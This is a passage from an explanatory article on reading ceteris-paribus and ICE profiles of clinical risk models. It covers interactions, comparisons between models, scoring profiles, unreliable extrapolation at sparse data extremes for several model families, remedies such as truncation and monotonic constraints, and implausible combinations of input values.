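The profiles for X₃ look different, although they come from the same interaction. In the formula, each one is flat except for a step at zero. The step's height is 10 × X₂, so it goes up for cases with a positive X₂ and down for the others, and the average is again flat. In the fitted model, nearly all the change happened between X₃ values of −0.025 and 0.025.

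In a second simulation, the outcome was X₁² + X₂ plus noise. Goldstein and colleagues used a model that could fit interactions, although the true relationship had none, and the individual curves were nearly identical parabolas at different heights. The average curve alone could not have shown the absence of an interaction, because it would be a parabola with or without one.

They found a similar contrast in real data from a depression trial, in which 156 people had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. A tree-based model predicted depression scores after 15 weeks from the treatment and 37 other inputs. Switching the treatment entry made no difference to the prediction on average, but it changed individual predictions by between −3 and +3 points, a clinically important range. The model generally predicted better results with therapy for married people and with the drug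 for unmarried people.

With 156 people and 37 inputs, a flexible model could easily find such a pattern by chance. Goldstein and colleagues therefore proposed a test modelled on a police line-up. The analyst fits a model that excludes the interaction, generates 19 artificial data sets from it, then refits the original type of model to each and plots the results. A viewer then tries to pick out the real plot among the 20, which a guess would do 5% of the time. Goldstein and colleagues judged the depression plot clearly identifiable, but found the evidence much weaker in a second example, on the acidity of white wine. They were judging their own plots, so an independent viewer would make the test more convincing.

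Later work has tried to replace the visual impression with a number. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) calculate the standard deviation of each individual curve and average the results. For X₂ in Goldstein and colleagues' formula, this average is about 2.9, while the standard deviation of the average curve is about zero. Palar and colleagues apply their method to wind turbines and aircraft wings, and they assume that the inputs are independent. This is reasonable for a designer choosing dimensions but rarely true of patients' measurements.

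Neither the number nor the plot identifies the other input involved. Colouring each curve by the value of a second input helps, and Goldstein and colleagues found the role of marital status this way. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) points out that a bundle of curves also doesn't show whether the model adds or multiplies its inputs.

### Patient 22

Padmanabhan and colleagues drew Patient 22's profiles over those of the other people in their heart-disease data. They had fitted the random forest to the whole dataset and kept no test set. Patient 22's predicted risk was 0.19 below the average on the probability scale.

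One plot covers the slope of the ST segment, a part of the heart tracing that can slope upwards, stay flat or slope downwards during exercise. Patient 22's curve moves in the same direction as the average curve and is below it at all three values. Changing the slope from upward to flat raises the predicted risk by very different amounts across patients, while the curves between flat and downward are mostly parallel. Higher maximum heart rates go with lower predicted risks, and the steepness of this curve varies from person to person.

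The different slopes are weak evidence of interactions, because the vertical axis shows risk and the patients start from different levels. The curves for ST depression, which measures how far the ST segment drops during exercise, are better evidence. Some are U-shaped and others go in only one direction, and changing the scale of the vertical axis cannot turn one shape into the other.

Even so, these patterns may not hold in new patients. Padmanabhan and colleagues caution that differences between curves can come from noise or overfitting. Patient 22 was also in the development data, so that patient's outcome may have shaped the curve near the dot. Padmanabhan and colleagues offer the example only as a demonstration, and it is useful for learning to read the plots but not for learning much about heart disease.

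### Comparing two models on the same patient

A second model can help separate patterns in the data from the effects of the first model's formula. In *Survival prediction modelling in patients with acute ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 893 people treated for a severe type of heart attack at a hospital in Kunming, China, 82 of whom died during follow-up. They built a Cox model and a random survival forest from the same 11 inputs, and drew profiles for Patient 204 with both.

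Shi and colleagues plot survival over time for patient 204, with separate curves for different values of each input and a red line for the patient's own value. The further apart the curves are, the more the input affects the prediction. Patient 204 had a diastolic blood pressure (the lower of the two readings) of 51, compared with a cohort average of 81, and a GRACE score, a standard measure of risk after a heart attack, of 181, close to the median of 182 among those who died.

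The forest's plots can be more specific to a patient than the Cox model's. A Cox model adds its terms on the log-hazard scale, where the hazard is the rate of death at a given moment. If the inputs enter as linear terms without interactions, as is usual, ten extra points of GRACE score multiply the hazard by the same factor for Patient 204 as for everyone else. Only the starting level is specific to the patient. The forest can give Patient 204 thresholds and slopes that other patients don't have.

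Shi and colleagues show both sets of profiles without interpreting them for this patient, but their other results suggest which inputs to look at. Across the cohort, GRACE score and diastolic pressure had a large effect in both models. Myoglobin, a protein that damaged muscle releases, and monocytes, a type of white blood cell, stood out only in the Cox model, and the blood protein globulin only in the forest. In their SHAP analysis of Patient 204, the absence of high blood lipids stood out as favourable in the Cox model, and the myoglobin level as favourable in the forest. Which inputs seem important to a doctor who sees only one model's plots would therefore depend on the model.

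The forest's higher reported accuracy is not enough reason to trust it over the Cox model. The forest put pairs of patients in the right order of survival 94% of the time, compared with 77% for the Cox model, but Shi and colleagues report these figures for the whole cohort and describe no separate test set. A forest can fit its development data too closely, so its real advantage is probably smaller.

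*Ceteris-paribus Profiles* shows a clearer disagreement between models for Henry, the Titanic passenger. A logistic regression and a random forest both predict a better chance of survival at younger ages, although the large increase begins below about age 20 in the regression and below about 13 in the forest. As the fare he paid increases, the regression's profile rises slightly and the forest's falls, so the gap between them widens. The broad effect of age is the safer finding because it appears in two very different models, while the direction for fare seems to depend on the choice of model. The age effect could still be wrong, because both models were trained on the same passengers and would share any bias in the records.

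### Summarising a profile in one number

A model with dozens of inputs produces dozens of profiles per patient, and most of them are dull. *Ceteris-paribus Oscillations*, a chapter of an online textbook, proposes ranking them by how far each curve moves away from the patient's own prediction. The measure is the average of

|h(z) − f(x)|

over the values z of the input, where h(z) is the height of the profile and f(x) is the patient's actual prediction. The bars mean that rises and falls both count as positive. A flat profile scores zero.

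Patient A's age profile at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 differs from 5.2% by 2.8, 0, 5.7, 16.2 and 32.5 percentage points, an average of 11.4. Her blood pressure profile at 80, 100, 120, 140 and 160 differs from 5.2% by an average of 1.5 points, so age ranks first.

Over half of the total for age comes from the point at 90. The calculation gave every age equal weight, although few patients may be that old. Another option is to weight each value by how common it is in the data. If 10% of patients were 50, 30% were 60, 35% were 70, 20% were 80 and 5% were 90, the average would drop from 11.4 to 7.1. The textbook chapter describes this version as preferable when the data are plentiful and unevenly spread. In its example, the number of siblings or spouses on board is the second most important variable for Henry with equal weights, but becomes less important when the weights follow the data, because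 most passengers travelled without any.

The number of possible values also affects the ranking. Henry's highest score is 0.337, for gender. Since gender has only two values in the data and one of them is his own, the average includes one zero, and the actual change in predicted survival is twice the score, 0.674. The forest would therefore predict a 92% chance of survival for a woman with Henry's other details, compared with 24.6% for him. An input with many values doesn't have its score halved.

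Unlike SHAP contributions, these scores don't sum to a meaningful total, and they don't indicate whether the curve rises or falls. They are most useful for choosing which profiles to look at.

An input can also get a low score even when the model relies on it heavily. The textbook chapter gives the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, each between 0 and 1. For a case where the first input is 0 and the second is 1, the first input's profile rises from 0 to 1, while the second's stays flat because the second input is always multiplied by 0. The second input therefore scores zero for this case, although the model treats the two inputs identically.

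### When two inputs act jointly

A two-input profile changes two of a patient's values at once:

h(z, w) = f(x with input j set to z and input k set to w).

The result is a surface, usually drawn as a coloured map. The two ordinary profiles show the predictions only along the horizontal and vertical lines through the patient's position on this map.

If age and pressure don't interact in the model, a reader can work out the rest of the map from those two lines by adding the changes in log-odds. Changing Patient A's age from 60 to 80 adds 1.6 to her log-odds, and lowering her systolic pressure from 100 to 80 adds 0.4, so both changes together add 2.0. Adding the changes in percentage points would give the wrong answer. The change in age alone raises her predicted risk by 16.2 points and the change in pressure alone by 2.4, which sum to 18.6, but both together raise it by 23.7 points, to 28.9%.

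When two inputs interact, their separate profiles may not show what happens when both change. In Lu and colleagues' decision tree, for example, a mass that scores 1 for both cell size and bare nuclei is classified as "benign". Raising either score alone doesn't change the classification, so both profiles are flat and would score zero for oscillation. Raising both scores to 2, however, changes the classification to "malignant".

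The function in R Documentation's *Ceteris Paribus 2D Plot* draws such maps. By default it uses 101 values for each of the two inputs, so each map takes 10,201 predictions. A model with 11 inputs has 55 pairs, so the full set takes about 561,000 predictions. A computer can calculate that many, but few people will study 55 maps for one patient, and many of the maps will include combinations of values that no patient has.

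Friedman's H-statistic, which Inglis and colleagues use in their displays, is one way to choose among the pairs. It compares the average prediction when two inputs change together with the sum of their separate average effects, and runs from 0 (no interaction) to 1. They found that it can be misleadingly high when the pair has hardly any effect, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. Their version leaves out the division, but correlated inputs can still inflate it. It also averages over patients, so it may give a low rank to a pair that strongly affects one patient's prediction.

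Another approach is to change several inputs together along a path that makes clinical sense. *SurvivEHR* (2026) describes a model trained on primary care records, and tests it on a hypothetical woman born in 1963 whose history follows that of a real patient. The researchers gave her three versions of the same record:

| Version | Smoking | Blood pressure | Body mass index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | non-smoker | 120/80 | 24 |
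| Moderate risk | ex-smoker | 140/90 | 28 |
| High risk | current smoker | 150/100 | 32 |

They also hid her recorded weights so that these couldn't contradict the new body mass index. The model predicted markedly higher risks of death, type 2 diabetes and heart failure for the high-risk version. These three records are closer to patients a doctor might meet than a record with only one altered value, but they don't show how much of the increase comes from smoking, blood pressure or weight. Separating the three effects would require further copies of her record, with each input changed alone and in pairs.

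## What does the curve show where few patients had such values?

At the ends of an input's range, where there is little or no data, a profile mostly shows how the model's type of formula extrapolates. Two models can agree closely for patients in their sixties and still give very different risks at 95. For example, Steve's four Covid profiles differ most at the oldest ages.

The plot doesn't show how many patients had values near each point on the curve. Suppose the development data contain 1,000 patients aged 30 to 100, and the software draws the curve on an evenly spaced grid of 101 points. There might be 200 patients between 65 and 72 and only four between 93 and 100, but each stretch has about ten grid points, joined by a line of the same thickness. A quantile grid puts fewer points in the sparse stretch, but the line still spans it. Most prediction functions also return one number per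 record, without a count of similar patients in the development data.

Readers often notice the end of the curve based on few patients. Risk tends to be highest at extreme values, so the curve climbs furthest or bends most sharply there.

### Logistic regression and splines

Where the data include few patients, a logistic regression extends its fitted line. Each year of age adds 0.08 to Patient A's log-odds at 95, as it does at 60, which gives a predicted risk of 47.5% at 95. The same formula gives 94% at 130, an age nobody has reached.

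The fitting procedure used all the patients to estimate the slope of 0.08. If most of them were between 55 and 80, the model's prediction at 95 depends largely on those younger patients. The effect of a small error in the slope grows with distance from their ages. Suppose slopes of 0.07 and 0.09 fitted the data almost equally well, and both gave Patient A a risk of 10.9% at age 70. At 75 the predictions would differ by about one percentage point (14.8% and 16.1%), but at 95 they would differ by 12 points (41% and 54%). Even that range assumes that the log-odds keep rising in a straight line after 80, which data from patients aged 55 to 80 can't confirm.

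A model's assumption about the relationship in regions without data is sometimes right. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) simulated data from a linear formula and fitted several types of model. The linear regression stayed accurate even in regions without data, while a random forest and a neural network deviated from the true relationship there. But the regression had the advantage of assuming a linear relationship when the true one was linear, and nobody can check whether that holds for real patients in a region without data.

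Splines let the line bend, even at the ends, where few patients determine its shape. Beyond the last knot, an ordinary cubic spline is a cubic curve, and two or three unexpected deaths among the patients there can send it steeply upwards. Analysts therefore often use a restricted cubic spline, which is a straight line on the log-odds scale beyond the outermost knots. They commonly place those knots near the 5th and 95th percentiles, so about one patient in ten has a value on a straight part.

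The restriction prevents wild swings, but the analyst chose to make the curve straight beyond the last knot. The pieces must join smoothly, so the straight line continues at the slope the curve has at that knot. If the knot is at 88 and risk rises steeply just before it, the curve keeps that slope to 100 and beyond.

Other splines have no fixed straight part but are penalized for bending. Where patients are few, the penalty outweighs the data and the curve straightens. *Discrete-Time Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Mortality Prediction* (2026) uses such splines for age, creatinine and ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Their effective degrees of freedom, a measure of flexibility that equals 1 for a straight line, were between 2.1 and 2.6. The risk of death rose more steeply at higher creatinine levels, and the confidence bands widened near the extremes,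 where there were fewer observations. Curves this stiff can't easily change direction near the end, so if risk did fall at the very highest creatinine levels, as it does in the pneumonia data that Lengerich and colleagues examined, this model could easily miss it.

### Decision trees and random forests

A decision tree's curve is flat beyond its last cut-off, because every more extreme value leads to the same final group of patients. Suppose a tree's last age cut-off is 85, and 3 of the 12 patients over 85 in the development data died. The tree then predicts a 25% risk at 86, 95 and 105. A 95% interval for that estimate runs from roughly 9% to 53%. One more death would have raised the prediction at every age over 85 to 33%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 17%.

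If Patient A's altered record ends up in this group once her age passes 85, the two models compare like this:

| Age | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| 86 | 30.6% | 25% |
| 90 | 37.8% | 25% |
| 95 | 47.5% | 25% |
| 100 | 57.4% | 25% |

At 95, the predictions are more than 22 percentage points apart. This gap comes from the model family, not from evidence about such patients, because the logistic regression's curve has to keep rising with age while the tree's has to level off. The logistic regression's 47.5% is inside the interval around the tree's 25%, and if all twelve patients had had a 47.5% risk, the chance of three or fewer deaths would still have been about one in ten. Most of the twelve were probably in their late eighties, so their outcomes give either model little evidence about 95-year-olds.

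The tree may have been unable to separate the patients over 95 from the rest. Tree software often lets the user set a minimum number of patients per final group, and a minimum of 12 would have ruled out this split even if every patient over 95 had died.

In a random forest, one tree may have its last age cut-off at 83 and another at 88. The forest's curve therefore levels off gradually and is flat beyond the highest cut-off across all the trees.

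Averaging within the final groups also pulls predictions at the ends of the range towards those in the interior. Suppose the true risks followed the logistic formula, and a tree's final group consisted of people like Patient A aged 85 and over, with an average age of 88. About 34% of them would die, so the tree would predict 34% for all of them. That is too high at 85, where the true risk would be 28.9%, and much too low at 95. The youngest patients, by contrast, get predictions that are too high. Hooker and Mentch call these errors "edge effects", and they make a forest's curve shallower than the true relationship near both ends.

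### Boosted trees and neural networks

In boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, so a handful of patients at the end of the range can move the curve a long way. Suppose five patients in the development data are over 100, the model so far predicts a 25% risk for each, and all five survived. In a common version of the method, with a typical setting that applies a tenth of each correction, the first tree that singles out this group lowers its predicted risk to 22.6%. Ten such trees lower it to about 9%.

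Those five survivals may be due to chance. If the true risk of death was 25%, all five patients would survive about 24% of the time. Developers can limit the effect of chance by requiring larger groups or penalising corrections based on few patients, but the curve doesn't show which settings they used.

If a neural network is built from hinge functions, its curve continues as a straight line on the log-odds scale after the last bend. If it is built from S-shaped functions, the curve eventually levels off. The direction or level at the end depends on weights that patients in the middle of the range do little to determine. Fitting usually starts from random weights, so two fits of the same network to the same patients can give similar predictions in the middle of the range but different ones at the ends.

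Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks, each with 20 hidden units, on simulated data and found that the networks' predictions varied much more away from the data. The empty regions in this simulation were rare combinations of two inputs, but the same thing can happen at the end of one input's range, where no nearby patients constrain the curve. Someone with a single fitted network sees only one of these curves and can't tell how much another network's curve would differ.

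### Tabular foundation models

The newest family is the tabular foundation model, a large neural network trained in advance on a huge number of data sets. TabPFN is the best-known example. Users supply the development data together with the new patient's record, and the network returns a prediction without being fitted in the usual sense. The steps for making a profile are the same as before, but its shape at the ends depends partly on data sets unrelated to medicine.

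In *TabPFN*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) test how version 2 of the model, which its developers trained on about 130 million artificial data sets, predicts beyond the range of the data it is given. They gave it either 11 or 31 points with inputs between −1 and 1, and asked for predictions at inputs from −4.5 to 4.5. Past the last point, the predictions stayed near the last observed outcome, much as a decision tree's would, even when the true relationship was a straight line that kept rising.

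Unlike a plain tree, TabPFN also returns a range of likely outcomes, and this range widened outside the data. When the true relationship was a straight line, the 95% intervals outside the data contained 93% to 98% of new outcomes, but for a parabola they contained only 43% to 68%. Gaussian process regression, an older method that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, did worse in both cases. A ceteris-paribus profile normally shows only the central prediction, so a reader would see the level line but not the widening range.

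The training procedure probably explains the flat ends. According to *From Tables to Time* (2025), the developers of version 2 split each artificial table at random into examples and test cases. The test cases therefore usually had outcomes within the range of the examples, so the network had little chance to learn how to continue a trend. In the same paper, forecasts based on version 2 stayed within or close to the range of past values.

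TabPFN 2.5, a later version, extrapolated better than version 2 in one test. In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned school and competition mathematics problems into tables of inputs and answers. They held back the rows with the largest answers, so the models had to predict values above nearly all those in the training data. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative when always guessing the average of the held-back answers would have done better. On the school-level problems with about 100 training rows, TabPFN 2.5 had a median R² of 0.76 and version 2 had −1.34. The forests and boosted trees scored between −5.2 and −3.4, because they can't predict a value above the largest one in their training data.

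These numbers don't transfer directly to a risk curve. The tables had exact answers without noise, and in most of the held-back rows every input was within its training range, so the test was more about extreme outcomes than extreme inputs. The outcomes in a risk model are usually 0 and 1, and no new patient's outcome can fall outside that range. The finding that two versions of one product can continue a trend in different ways does carry over.

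The evidence for yes-or-no outcomes comes from a much smaller experiment. In *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, McCarter (2025) gave the first version of TabPFN two training cases, one of each class, at −1 and +1. A logistic curve would keep approaching 0 and 1 beyond these points, but TabPFN's predicted probability turned back toward 0.5. McCarter describes the curves from version 2 as "bumpy".

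A curve that turns back towards uncertainty would be hard to interpret in a patient's profile, though the behaviour seems sensible. The experiment had one case of each class, so the average risk and complete uncertainty were both 50%, and it can't show which of them the curve was approaching. If only 5% of patients have the outcome, a curve that drifts towards 5% at extreme ages means something very different for the patient than one that drifts towards 50%.

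In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of these models, including four versions of TabPFN, on groups of people unlike those in the training data. The models generally became worse at separating people with the outcome from people without it. The largest losses were in predicting raised blood lead in children, where the researchers split the training and test groups by household poverty. Pretraining on a different kind of data didn't remove the problem. This is evidence against assuming that extensive pretraining makes a model safe at the extremes, although a drop in how well a model ranks people overall doesn't show the shape of any one curve.

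Zhang and colleagues mention that the developers have since released versions 3 and 3.5, so findings about version 2 may already be out of date for new users. Anyone who publishes a profile from such a model should give the model's version number.

### A pneumonia model in which risk falls after 100

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that lets doctors and data scientists edit a model's curves by hand. One of the models edited with it predicts death from pneumonia. Its developers fitted it to data on 14,199 patients, with 46 inputs per patient. Like the model Lengerich and colleagues used, it adds up one curve per input.

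The age curve rises from −0.4 for patients in their twenties to 0.5 for those in their nineties, which multiplies the odds of death by about 2.5. Past 100, it drops to roughly the level for patients 30 years younger. The team had loaded a random sample of 5,000 training patients into the tool, and only 28 were over 100. If the sample was typical, the full training data had about 56. Ages over 100 take up around 7% of the horizontal axis, which runs from 18 to 106, but only about 0.6% of the patients were that old.

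The model adds its curves together, so every patient's age profile has the same drop. A 60-year-old's profile would show her risk falling steeply after age 100, based on a few dozen people who may have little in common with her.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the drop may come from a few unusual patients in a small group, or that people who live past 100 may have "good genes" that help them recover. It could also be that the frailest centenarians with pneumonia tend to stay in their nursing homes, which would make the ones in hospital data healthier than centenarians in general. A few mistyped birth years could also cause the drop by putting younger people into such a small group. The curve looks the same under all four explanations, and Wang and colleagues say that finding the true effect of age would take further causal analysis.

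They found a similar bend in a model for children. The model used data from 26,564 patients at a large hospital to predict which would be treated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One input was systolic blood pressure, measured as the difference from normal for the child's age. Very low pressure is a danger sign in sepsis, but the predicted risk rises only until pressure is 15 units below normal, then falls. Of the 5,000 children in the sample, 118 had readings between 10 and 20 below normal, and only 19 had lower readings.

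Wang and colleagues think readings more than 20 below normal are most likely errors, for instance from a badly fitted cuff. Such errors could produce the fall if a nurse sees an impossible reading, repeats the measurement and gets a normal one, and the child goes home without treatment while the first reading stays in the record. The temperature data had the same problem, with an axis that started at 10°F.

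The curve for a laboratory test also depends on who gets tested. Doctors order many tests only when they already suspect something, or repeat them in patients they are watching closely. The people with extreme results are therefore a selected group with unusually close care. If the model has no input for the reason behind the test, their better or worse survival will appear in the curve as an effect of the result itself.

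### Bends that more patients would not remove

Small numbers of patients don't explain every implausible bend. Lengerich and colleagues, whose pneumonia curves showed lower risk at very high creatinine, looked for the same pattern in three sets of intensive-care records. In the most recent set, which has 76,540 hospital stays, the risk of death was highest at creatinine levels between 3 and 5 mg/dL and fell sharply at higher levels. This drop was stronger than in the previous set.

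They again attribute this to treatment. The use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis for critically ill patients, rises sharply at a creatinine level of 3 and again at 6. Patients with the highest levels are therefore the most likely to have a machine filtering their blood in place of their kidneys.

The same thing happens with blood sodium. The healthy range is 135 to 145 mEq/L, and the risk of death rises on either side of it but starts to fall above 150. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes from about 150 upwards. The drop appears in all three sets of records, collected over three decades, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although Lengerich and colleagues accept that sparse data may produce some of the sudden changes in their curves.

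A model that predicts deaths under current care should have this drop in its sodium curve, because patients with such values did survive more often. But using the same curve to decide who can go without treatment would be dangerous.

It is also not always obvious which shape is plausible. Demographers disagree about whether death rates keep rising after 110 or level off. *Does the risk of death continue to rise among supercentenarians?* (2018) criticises an analysis that found a continued rise among people born between 1884 and 1894. Only three of them reached 115, and the end of the curve was fixed by the statistical software, which automatically set the probability of dying at the last age to 100%, although Jeanne Calment lived to 122. A doctor who calls a tree model's plateau at age 105 implausible may be right, but there is hardly any data to prove it.

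### Truncating, constraining and smoothing

A modeller who distrusts the end of a curve can change it. The bluntest method is to truncate the input by replacing every value beyond a limit with the limit before the data reach the model. If Patient A's model had the same coefficients but treated everyone over 90 as 90, her predicted risk would be 37.8% at 90, 95 and 105.

Truncation stops a few extreme values, including typing errors, from changing the slope of the whole line, and it prevents absurd predictions far outside the data. But the model then predicts the same risk for a creatinine of 6 as for one of 12, even if the difference matters. When the modeller truncates before fitting, the patients beyond the limit also affect the prediction at the limit. If age is truncated at 90, for example, the predicted risk at 90 reflects both 90-year-olds and everyone older.

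Wang and colleagues made a similar change to the pneumonia model after fitting it. They raised the curve for patients over 100 to the level of slightly younger patients, because the physician in the group feared that the drop would deprive old people of care. After the edit, the model wrongly predicted death for two of the 28 patients, both of whom had survived. These two errors lowered accuracy in the whole sample of 5,000 by 0.0004. Overall accuracy is therefore little help in choosing a curve's shape at its ends, where almost any shape would score about the same. The tool also showed that the edit affected mostly women, since more women than men live past 100.

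In the sepsis model, the team levelled the blood-pressure curve at pressures below its peak. This raises the predicted risk for readings that are probably errors, so it may cause false alarms. The physician preferred false alarms to missed cases of sepsis, a judgement about harm that can't come from 19 children's data. At the other end of the curve, the predicted risk jumps for pressures more than 95 above normal. The team thought those readings were probably errors too, but left the jump in place for the same reason.

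A monotonic constraint requires that the predicted risk either never fall or never rise as the input increases. Many boosting programs can enforce it during fitting by rejecting any split that would violate it. The constraint can also be applied to a finished curve. Wang and colleagues do this with isotonic regression, which finds the curve closest to the original that satisfies the constraint, giving more weight to values with more patients.

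Suppose 14 of 40 patients in their nineties died (35%), and none of the five patients over 100 did. Because the rate is lower in the older group, the method merges the two groups and gives both the combined rate of 14 out of 45, or 31%. The prediction for patients over 100 now comes almost entirely from people in their nineties. The curve no longer falls at the oldest ages, but the data still include only five patients over 100.

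The constraint also has to match how risk actually varies. Body temperature and breathing rate are dangerous at both extremes, so it would be wrong to make predicted risk only rise or only fall over the whole range. Wang and colleagues applied their constraint only to selected parts of the range. Where treatment causes a real drop in risk, as with sodium, a constraint makes the model less accurate for patients who receive the usual care. That may be acceptable in a tool for deciding who needs attention, but the curve then no longer shows how often patients with those values died.

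Smoothing spreads a sudden change over a wider range. In the pneumonia model, the predicted probability of death jumped by 4.89% between ages 86 and 87, and the team replaced the curve between 81 and 87 with a straight line. In the sepsis model, they considered doing the same for fast breathing but decided against it because a straight line would have erased a plateau between 8 and 28 breaths a minute above normal. Rates in this range are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who probably don't have sepsis. The monotonic tool removed the curve's small dips and left the plateau mostly intact.

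Smoothing removes real jumps in the curve along with accidental ones. At an end of the range with few patients, a smoother curve also relies more on patients with less extreme values. It looks more believable, which is a disadvantage if it is otherwise no better.

One of seven data scientists who tried the tool liked it but worried that, if curves can be changed by hand, "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Another preferred to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern. That seems only a little more objective, since somebody still decides in advance which pattern to accept.

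All of these remedies can leave a flat stretch at the end of the curve. If Patient A's profile is level from 90 onwards because an analyst capped age at 90, the plateau is not evidence that risk stops rising at that age. The plateau that Lengerich and colleagues found for blood urea nitrogen between 40 and 80 mg/dL is different, because their model was free to keep rising there. The two look alike on a plot, and so does the flat end of a decision tree's curve. To tell them apart, a reader needs the model's code or a record of what its developers did to the input. The editing tool records the time and a description of every change, and its users must confirm each edit before saving the model.

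## What if the combination of values never occurs?

A profile can also leave the data while the input being varied is still within its usual range. Many people weigh 95 kg and many have an 82 cm waist, but hardly anyone has both. If a model uses both and the analyst raises only a slim patient's weight, the altered record soon describes a person who is unlikely to exist. Unlike the mismatched body mass index, this combination breaks no rule of arithmetic, so recalculating other columns can't fix it.

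Suppose that weight in some invented population averages 80 kg with a standard deviation of 15, and waist averages 94 cm with a standard deviation of 12. Both follow normal distributions, and their correlation is 0.9. About 95% of the people with a given waist then have weights in these ranges:

| Waist | Usual weights at that waist |
|---|---|
| 82 cm | 53 to 80 kg |
| 94 cm | 67 to 93 kg |
| 106 cm | 80 to 107 kg |

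The data support the slimmest patient's curve only up to 80 kg, the average weight, and the curve for the patient with the 106 cm waist only from 80 kg up. About one person in six weighs more than 95 kg, but fewer than one in 100,000 people with an 82 cm waist do. A histogram of weights under the plot wouldn't show this gap, because it would include people of every waist size and so have plenty of data at 95 kg. Trimming the grid to the 5th and 95th percentiles wouldn't help much either, because the curve would still run to about 105 kg. Padmanabhan and colleagues advise readers to interpret results only within the range of the observed data, and here that range differs for each patient.

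Some combinations are absurd rather than merely rare. The textbook chapter *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* gives the example of a five-room flat of 20 square metres. Hooker and Mentch mention pregnant men, and *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children.

### A simulation with an empty quadrant

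Goldstein and colleagues built a data set with a gap in it to see what a random forest would do there. The formula was

Y = 10 X₁² + [1 if X₂ ≥ 0, otherwise 0] + random noise,

with both inputs between −1 and 1. In a third of the cases both inputs were negative, in a third only X₁ was positive, and in a third only X₂ was. They were never positive together. Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 cases, fitted the forest and drew every case's profile for X₁.

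The cases with a positive X₂ all had a negative X₁, so the data included no cases like those in the right half of their curves, where X₁ is positive. The forest's predictions still rose there roughly in proportion to X₁², as they did for the other cases. This is probably because the X₁ term ranges from 0 to 10 and the X₂ term only from 0 to 1. Most splits would then be on X₁, and the altered records would fall into groups with cases that had a similar X₁ but a negative X₂.

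The extrapolation agrees with the formula, but no data from the empty quadrant support it. If the formula had made Y fall there, the 1,000 cases would have been the same, and so would the forest. Goldstein and colleagues let the user decide whether such behaviour is acceptable, and they expect other algorithms to extrapolate differently.

They could see the gap because their figure marked each case with a dot, and none of the dots on those curves was in the right half. A single patient's profile has only one dot, so it wouldn't show the same gap.

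### Skin thickness in younger women

The diabetes data that Goldstein and colleagues used contain a gap of this kind. Of the 332 Pima Indian women, 109 had diabetes. A random forest with seven inputs misclassified 22% of the women in its out-of-bag predictions, whereas predicting "no diabetes" for everyone would have misclassified 33%.

One input was the thickness of the skinfold at the back of the upper arm, a rough measure of obesity. The average curve rises with thickness, as expected. Many women's individual curves are flat at high values, while for others the log-odds rise much more than the average curve. The steepest curves belong mainly to younger women, and Goldstein and colleagues note that the estimated effect of thick skinfolds for these women is an extrapolation.

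So the most striking pattern in the figure, an apparent interaction between age and skin thickness, comes from combinations that hardly occur in the data. It may arise partly because the curves start at different risks. If the forest groups the altered records with older women who have thick skinfolds, everyone's curve ends at a similar risk, say 40%. If a young woman starts at 5% and an older woman at 25%, their risks then rise by 2.5 and 0.7 on the log-odds scale. The young woman's profile would suggest that thick skinfolds are especially dangerous for her, although the training data included hardly any young women with thick skinfolds.

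A neural network that predicts ratings of white wine produced something similar. For wines with little alcohol, the predicted rating falls as pH rises, then turns upwards at pH values that none of the low-alcohol wines in the data had. Goldstein and colleagues think the upturn came from the wines with more alcohol, whose predicted ratings rise with pH.

### Why a forest borrows from distant patients

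Hooker and Mentch explain how this borrowing happens. Their simplest simulation had two inputs between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The outcome was the first input, x₁, plus a little noise, so the second input had no effect. They generated 200 cases and fitted a random forest, then repeated this 100 times to average out chance differences between samples.

On a plot of x₁ against x₂, the cases lie in a band along the diagonal, from bottom left to top right. Take a case at (0.1, 0.1) and raise only x₁ to 0.9. A tree then arrives at its prediction as follows:

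1. The altered record is at (0.9, 0.1), in the bottom right corner, where there are no cases.
2. Each split in the tree uses one input, so each final group occupies a rectangle on the plot. The prediction is the average outcome of the cases inside it.
3. Every final group contains at least one case, so the rectangle around the altered record must stretch as far as the diagonal band.
4. Some rectangles stretch upwards, to cases where both inputs are near 0.9. Others stretch to the left, to cases where both are near 0.1.
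5. The first kind gives a prediction near 0.9, which is right, and the second kind gives one near 0.1. The forest averages them.

If 70% of the trees stretched upwards and 30% to the left, the forest would predict 0.66 where the true value is 0.9, so the profile for x₁ would be too shallow. The profile for x₂, which should be flat, would rise, because changing x₂ from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the same case to the top left corner, where the same split gives 0.34 instead of the true 0.1. These percentages are invented, and real rectangles also reach cases in the middle of the band. Hooker and Mentch found that almost any case in the data could share a final group with a record in the corner.

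The trees split on x₂ even though it has no effect, because in these data a high x₂ nearly always means a high x₁. A split on x₂ therefore separates high outcomes from low ones almost as well as a split on x₁. A random forest also normally considers only a random selection of the inputs at each split, and sometimes x₁ isn't among them. Splitting on x₂ instead of x₁ makes little difference for cases near the diagonal, so fitting does not penalize it.

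Similarly, if the risk of diabetes depended only on waist, a forest's profile for weight would probably still rise, most steeply at weights that are unusual for someone with the patient's waist.

### Neural networks and linear models

Hooker and Mentch's neural networks disagree away from the data for a different reason. Near the diagonal, x₁, x₂ and their average are almost equal, so a network that has learned any of them fits the data about equally well. At (0.9, 0.1), however, the three values are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. Hooker and Mentch compare the problem to the wild swings of high-degree polynomials beyond the data they were fitted to.

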